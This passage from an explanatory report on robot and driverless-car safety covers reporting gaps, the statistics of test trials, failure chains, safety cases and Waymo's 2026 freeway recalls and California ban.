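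Changes in reporting rules can also be mistaken for changes in safety. Before the federal threshold of $1,000 for minor crashes took effect in June 2025, any property damage counted, so the number of reports could fall without any car driving better. A chart that joins California's old disengagement counts to its new counts of system failures would be just as misleading. Adding up reports from different agencies can count one crash several times, because California's reporting duties overlap with the federal order and with other state and local rules, according to Inside Global Tech, a law firm's blog.

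Some events never reach a regulator because nobody reports them. In January 2023, San Francisco's transportation authority described emergency calls about robotaxis that had blocked lanes for minutes to hours. It thought the calls covered only a fraction of such stops, because many happened late at night and most people wouldn't think to call 911 about a stationary car.

Two independent lists can give an estimate of how many events are missing. Suppose a company reports 60 immobilisations in a quarter. The city's dispatchers have a list of 40 that meet the same definition, and 30 appear on both lists. The company therefore reported 30 of the 40 that the dispatchers knew about, or 75%. If it reported the same share of all immobilisations, the total is

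60 ÷ 0.75 = 80

The two lists together contain 70 different events, so about ten are on neither. This method assumes that being on one list doesn't make an event more likely to be on the other. In practice, a car that blocks a busy junction is likely to be on both, and one that stops on a quiet street at 3 am may be on neither, so the true total is probably higher than 80.

California's immobilisation reports allow this comparison for robotaxis because they give the time of each incident and its coordinates to four decimal places, or about 11 metres. Police notices may provide another list, though of traffic violations rather than immobilisations. Since 1 July 2026, officers have been able to issue a notice when a driverless car appears to break a traffic law. The company must send the notice to the department within 72 hours of receiving it, or within 24 if the officer marks it as urgent.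 Reports on privately owned cars can omit the time and place, so nobody outside the company can make the comparison for them.

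## Deciding how much testing is enough

Incident reports are available only after robots enter service, so somebody has to decide from test results whether a robot is ready. After a serious failure, somebody also has to decide whether the robot can return to service. Both decisions depend on how many trials the testers ran, which faults they chose and how closely the trials resembled real use.

### What a clean record supports

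Suppose the warehouse robot stops correctly in 60 trials out of 60. Its failure rate could still be well above zero, because a robot that fails now and then can get through 60 trials by luck. If it fails in a share p of trials, the chance that it gets through n trials without a failure is

(1 − p)ⁿ

Testers usually find the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%. For 60 trials that value is 4.9%, so they can claim, at 95% confidence, that the robot fails in no more than about 5% of such trials. For any n trials without a failure, 3 ÷ n is a quick approximation of this value.

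A claim of 99% reliability takes many more trials, and more again if the test allows a failure:

| Failures allowed | Trials for a 95% claim | Trials for a 99% claim | Chance that a robot with a 0.1% failure rate passes the 99% test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 59 | 299 | 74% |
| 1 | 93 | 473 | 92% |
| 2 | 124 | 628 | 97% |

A company might pay for the longer test because the 299-trial version rejects about a quarter of robots that are ten times better than they need to be (last column).

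Testers have to choose a row before they start. If they plan 299 trials, see one failure and then extend the test to 473, a robot that fails in exactly 1% of trials has a 7.6% chance of passing instead of 5%. If the developers change the software after a failure, the earlier trials tested a different version, so the count normally starts again from zero.

The claim also covers only the conditions tested. Unplugging the scanner 299 times in one dry aisle shows very little about a wet loading dock.

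The same arithmetic applies to road miles. California DMV's *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* requires most companies to drive at least 50,000 test miles before they apply to offer a public service. If a type of failure never occurs in those miles, it could still occur about once every 16,700 miles. At that rate, a fleet that drives a million miles a week would have about 60 such failures a week. Test miles are therefore a poor way to check the response to rare faults, but testers can inject those faults as often as they like.

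### Multiplying along the chain

A good outcome after a failure needs several steps to work in turn. Suppose the warehouse robot detects 95% of its failures. When it detects one, it stops in time in 99% of cases. After a stop, notice reaches the supervisor in 98% of cases, and after notice, recovery succeeds in 90%. The whole chain works in

0.95 × 0.99 × 0.98 × 0.90 = 83% of failures

Out of 10,000 failures, the results would be:

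| Result | Failures |
|---|---|
| The robot doesn't detect the failure | 500 |
| It detects the failure but doesn't stop in time | 95 |
| It stops, but nobody hears about it | 188 |
| The supervisor hears, but recovery fails | 922 |
| Every step works | 8,295 |

More cases fail at recovery than at any other stage, but the 595 in the first two rows are the most likely to hurt somebody. Raising the recovery rate to 95% would lift the total to 88% without reducing those 595. Raising detection to 98% would lift the total only to 86% but would halve the number of dangerous cases. Testers should therefore report the rows as well as the total.

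Multiplying the rates is exact if each rate comes from runs in which all the earlier steps worked. It can mislead if testers measure each step in a separate trial, because failures at different steps may share a cause. If a weak radio link causes both lost notices and failed remote repairs, the same runs fail at both steps, and the true total is higher than the product.

With backups, the error is in the opposite direction, which is more dangerous. Suppose two monitors each miss 10% of failures. If their misses were unrelated, both would miss only 1% of failures. But if they share a camera and it is frozen in 5% of failures, both will miss all of those, plus any others they happen to miss together, for a total of more than 5%.

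A shared cause can also produce many failures at once. An 83% success rate might mean that a few robots need help every day, or that nearly everything works for months until a blackout makes the whole fleet fail in one evening. A blackout in San Francisco nearly overwhelmed Waymo's remote help.

The best protection is to test the whole chain, from the injected fault to the finished recovery. Sixty clean trials of the whole chain support a claim that it works at least 95% of the time. Sixty clean trials of each of the four steps would take 240 trials, and if each step's reliability were the lowest consistent with its results, the chain would work only 82% of the time. Separate trials are still useful for finding the weak step.

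### Spending a limited number of trials

Few testers can afford 299 trials of every fault, so they have to decide which faults matter most. Frequency alone is a bad guide. In this invented example, a tester has 300 trials for three faults:

| Fault | Times a year | Cost if the robot handles it badly | Frequency × cost | Trials |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missed grasp | 2,000 | $5 | $10,000 | 30 |
| Lost link | 50 | $200 | $10,000 | 30 |
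| Frozen scanner | 2 | $40,000 | $80,000 | 240 |

If the tester had allocated trials in proportion to how often each fault occurs, the frozen scanner would have got less than one trial. Missed grasps might need even fewer than 30, because the robot produces 2,000 a year on its own and the log already records how it handles them. Any fault that could injure someone should get a minimum number of trials, however rare it is.

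The plan should also change as results come in. If the robot fails three of its first ten frozen-scanner trials, running the other 230 would only measure a defect the developers already have to fix.

Some of the faults used in testing should be kept secret from the developers. People who know the test will prepare for it, even if they mean well, and a learned model can get good at recognizing failures produced in one way without learning to recognize failures in general. Guardian, for example, did well on failures like those in its training data but no better than guessing on recordings of a different arm.

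Testers need to keep some types of fault secret from the developers, not just the exact time and place of known faults. The developers might know that the test includes a frozen scanner, but not that it includes a scanner knocked a few degrees out of line. If the robot passes 98% of the open trials and 70% of the secret ones, the open result is a poor guide to how it will perform in the warehouse. Once a robot fails a secret trial, its developers need to know why, so the tester has to move that fault to the open list and think of a new secret one.

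### Simulated faults and real ones

A simulator can run thousands of combinations of fault, timing, load and lighting overnight without risking injury. Tests on real hardware are slow, but they reveal faults that nobody programmed into the simulator, such as the ways brakes fade and cables snag. Testers usually search widely in simulation, then confirm the results on hardware.

Researchers still know little about how well simulated failures predict real ones. The camera trials by Suh and colleagues are one of the few direct comparisons, and results from the real arm agreed only partly with the simulation. With ten real trials per condition, the comparison could have detected only large differences. The published results for FailBench, ActFovea and Backtrack come entirely from simulation. I would use a simulator to choose which faults to try first, but not to estimate the failure rate in a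 safety claim.

A tester can measure how far to trust a particular simulator. Suppose it runs 10,000 cases and the robot fails 1,000 of them. The tester picks 20 of the failed cases and 40 of the passed ones at random and repeats them on the real robot:

| Result in simulation | Cases | Repeated on hardware | Real failures | Estimated real failures in all cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Failed | 1,000 | 20 | 16 | 800 |
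| Passed | 9,000 | 40 | 4 | 900 |

Although 80% of the failures the simulator predicted were real, the cases it passed probably contain at least as many real failures as it found. The estimate of 900 missed failures is based on only 40 repeats, so the true number could be anywhere from about 250 to 2,100. A tester who checks only the predicted failures, which is tempting when hardware is expensive, would never see the ones the simulator missed.

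California allows some simulation but doesn't let it replace road testing. A company that asks to change certain operating conditions in its permit must update its safety case, and can support the update with road tests or simulation. Most companies must also drive another 25,000 test miles.

### The safety case

Showing that a machine is safe enough requires both test results and an argument that explains which claim each result supports and why the claims together are sufficient. This structured argument, with the evidence attached, is called a *safety case*. The California DMV defines it as a "compelling, comprehensible, and valid case" that the automated driving system doesn't pose an unreasonable risk.

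The argument starts from a broad claim, which for the warehouse robot might be that a scanner failure won't lead to a collision with a person. That claim depends on narrower ones: the robot detects the failure within half a second, stops within a certain distance, and stays still until someone has checked it. Each narrower claim needs its own evidence, such as 299 clean fault injections, and its own assumptions, such as a dry floor. If the floor turns out to be wet, a reader can see which claim fails.

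UL 4600, a standard for the safety of autonomous products first published in 2020, makes the safety case its central requirement. It lists what the safety case has to consider, including faults, degraded modes and departures from the operating domain, but sets no pass marks for driving performance. The company has to justify its own methods and limits. The standard also calls for *safety performance indicators*, measurements taken in service that show whether a claim in the safety case still holds.

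California's 2026 rules require a description of the safety case with 14 elements. None of the 14 is devoted to fallback, although the rules separately ask how the car reaches a minimal risk condition, so a company has to bring the material together. A good section on fallback would contain roughly the following:

| Content | Example for a driverless car | Closest element in California's list |
|---|---|---|
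| What triggers the fallback | Frozen camera, sudden fog, closed lane | Operating domain |
| A measurable claim for each trigger | The car leaves the live lane in at least 95% of trials | Validation testing |
| The evidence, with every failed trial | Results for each fault and software version | Validation testing |
| What depends on remote staff | Response times, average and longest network delay | Remote operations |
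| What happens after the stop | Practice runs with firefighters | Incident response, first responders |
| What would prove the claim wrong | A limit on long stops per million miles | Safety management |

California is stricter about some rows than others. The company must give its average and longest network delays and explain how it tested the car's operation with them. But the description only "may include" how the company's tests cover dangerous situations, both known ones and ones nobody has thought of yet.

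### Arguments written to persuade

The main criticism of safety cases is that the company that wants the permit writes them. Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, has argued that people who set out to show a system is safe tend to look for evidence that it is, and that they would learn more by trying to show it is unsafe. The word "compelling" in California's definition doesn't solve this problem, because readers can find an argument compelling just because it is well written.

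The standard warning is the Nimrod, a British military aircraft that caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006, killing all 14 people on board. The aircraft had a safety case, but Charles Haddon-Cave's official review (2009) found that the people who prepared it had assumed the aircraft was safe because it had flown for decades, and had missed a serious fire hazard they should have found.

Defenders of safety cases reply that an independent reviewer can challenge the argument more easily when the company has written it down claim by claim. UL 4600 calls for independent assessment. California's department is allowed but not required to consult outside experts when it reviews a case.

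Independence isn't enough either. The Nimrod had an independent adviser, and Haddon-Cave also criticised that adviser for approving work it hadn't examined properly. A reviewer needs the raw results and the power to order new trials, and should choose some of the secret faults. A regulator can test the reviewers by planting, say, ten errors in a copy of the safety case, such as a missing failed trial or results from an old software version, and counting how many they find. If they find only three, their review shouldn't give anybody much confidence.

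### Waymo's return to the freeway

Deciding whether to restart after a failure is harder than the first approval in one respect, because the company has to show that it has fixed a fault it missed before. Waymo faced this decision several times in 2026.

Waymo opened freeway rides to the public in November 2025. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), which contains Waymo's account, lists six events in Phoenix on 11 and 19 April in which cars drove past ramp closure signs into planned construction zones. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved how its operations handled closures. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes with active construction, and Waymo paused freeway driving the next day.

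On 8 June, Waymo decided to recall 3,871 driving systems. According to the filing, the software failed to recognise the construction zone, gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards on the freeway, or both. The first version of the filing, which NHTSA received on 17 June, described the remedy only in general terms. According to an amended version of 2 July, the new software recognises construction zones better, gives them more weight against other hazards and slows the car when it may be inside one. Waymo also made it easier for remote assistants to help a car that had entered a construction zone.

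Waymo restarted freeway operations on 25 June, according to the amended filing. Engadget's *Waymos are starting to run on freeways again* (2026) reports that passengers returned to freeway trips in Phoenix on 29 July, with other cities to follow. Waymo said the service would include construction areas, according to Gizmodo.

Waymo cars began entering closed lanes again. On 5 November, three drove into a construction zone on US 101, and the next day another tried to pass highway patrol vehicles that were holding back traffic (Kelety, 2026, *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California*). Infobae's *Waymo retira 4.500 robotaxis en EE. UU* (2026) counts 11 entries into closed lanes since 1 October. It dates three of them to 9 November, three days after Waymo changed its operating limits to keep cars away from closures. Either there were two incidents with three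 cars each or one of the dates is wrong. Waymo reported no collisions or injuries.

California banned Waymo's driverless cars from its freeways on 11 November, and Waymo suspended freeway rides in every city the same day. The state called the cars an "imminent hazard", which under its rules means that severe injury is substantially likely if operations continue until an investigation is complete. This let the state act before anyone had established the cause. The 2026 rules also let it restrict where a company drives, as the California DMV explains, so Waymo kept its service on city streets.

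Waymo filed a second freeway recall on 19 November but was still working on the remedy, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*. The article also describes a federal inquiry into whether an earlier fix, meant to keep Waymo's cars from passing stopped school buses, had failed too. Most of the school bus violations came after Waymo said it had installed that fix.

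### A test that might have exposed the fault

The June recall filing lists what Waymo changed but gives no test results, so an outsider can't tell how many closures the new software had faced before passengers returned. A small test would have shown little. If a car with the new software wrongly entered one closure in 500, it would still have an 89% chance of getting through 60 closures without a mistake. Ruling out that error rate at 95% confidence would take about 1,500 closures without a mistake. At the same rate, a fleet that meets 5,000 closures a week would wrongly enter about ten of them each week.

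The dates also suggest that the number of different closures matters more than the number of cars. Five of the April events happened on one day, and all seven May events happened on another. Several cars with the same software probably met the same layout and made the same mistake. Likewise, 100 cars that pass one closure correctly are closer to one successful trial than to 100.

What follows is inference, because Waymo hasn't published a detailed cause for the November entries. The most obvious test of a fix is to replay the recordings from April and May, but a car can pass that test and still fail at a closure with different cones. The filing's two causes point to a harder test, in which the car has to recognise a closure while something else on the road demands its attention. On a closed track, a tester could combine:

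- five cone layouts, including one with a gap wide enough for a car
- four distractions: a slow lorry ahead, debris, a car cutting in, or none
- daylight, darkness, and darkness with flashing work lights
- advance notice of the closure switched on or off

That makes 120 combinations, or about 300 runs if each is repeated two or three times. The last item may matter most. Part of Waymo's response was to identify planned closures in advance and keep cars away from them. This is sensible in service, but it can hide a weakness in the software's ability to recognise closures. Testers can switch off the advance notice to see what the car does when notice is late or wrong.

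The trial should continue after a car enters the closed lane. According to The Straits Times, Waymo described the second recall as covering cars that enter a closed lane and keep driving in it. The tester should start some runs with the car already among the cones, then measure how soon it slows down, whether it requests help and where it stops. A car that always slowed to a stop within a few metres would still have a recognition fault, but it would put road workers in much less danger than one that kept driving.

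This test could also have missed the fault, for instance if the November entries depended on something that isn't on the list. Bringing driverless cars back gradually limits the harm from such a gap. Waymo is continuing freeway tests with specialists behind the wheel, who can stop a car before it reaches the cones. If a replay shows that a stopped car would have gone in, the tester should count that as a wrong entry. The company could then send out a few driverless cars at hours when crews are rarely at work, and add more only after the cars have met a set number of different closures without entering any.

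California's DMV will review its ban on Waymo robotaxis using freeways once the company provides evidence that its cars can detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other situations on the road, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*. The reported conditions don't specify a number of trials. If the DMV wanted 99% reliability at closures, it could ask Waymo to test its cars at 299 different closures, chosen by an outside reviewer, without a car wrongly entering any of them. Even that would allow up to one mistake in 100 closures, which is far too many for a fleet of thousands, so the DMV would also need to decide how many wrong entries in regular service would bring back the ban.
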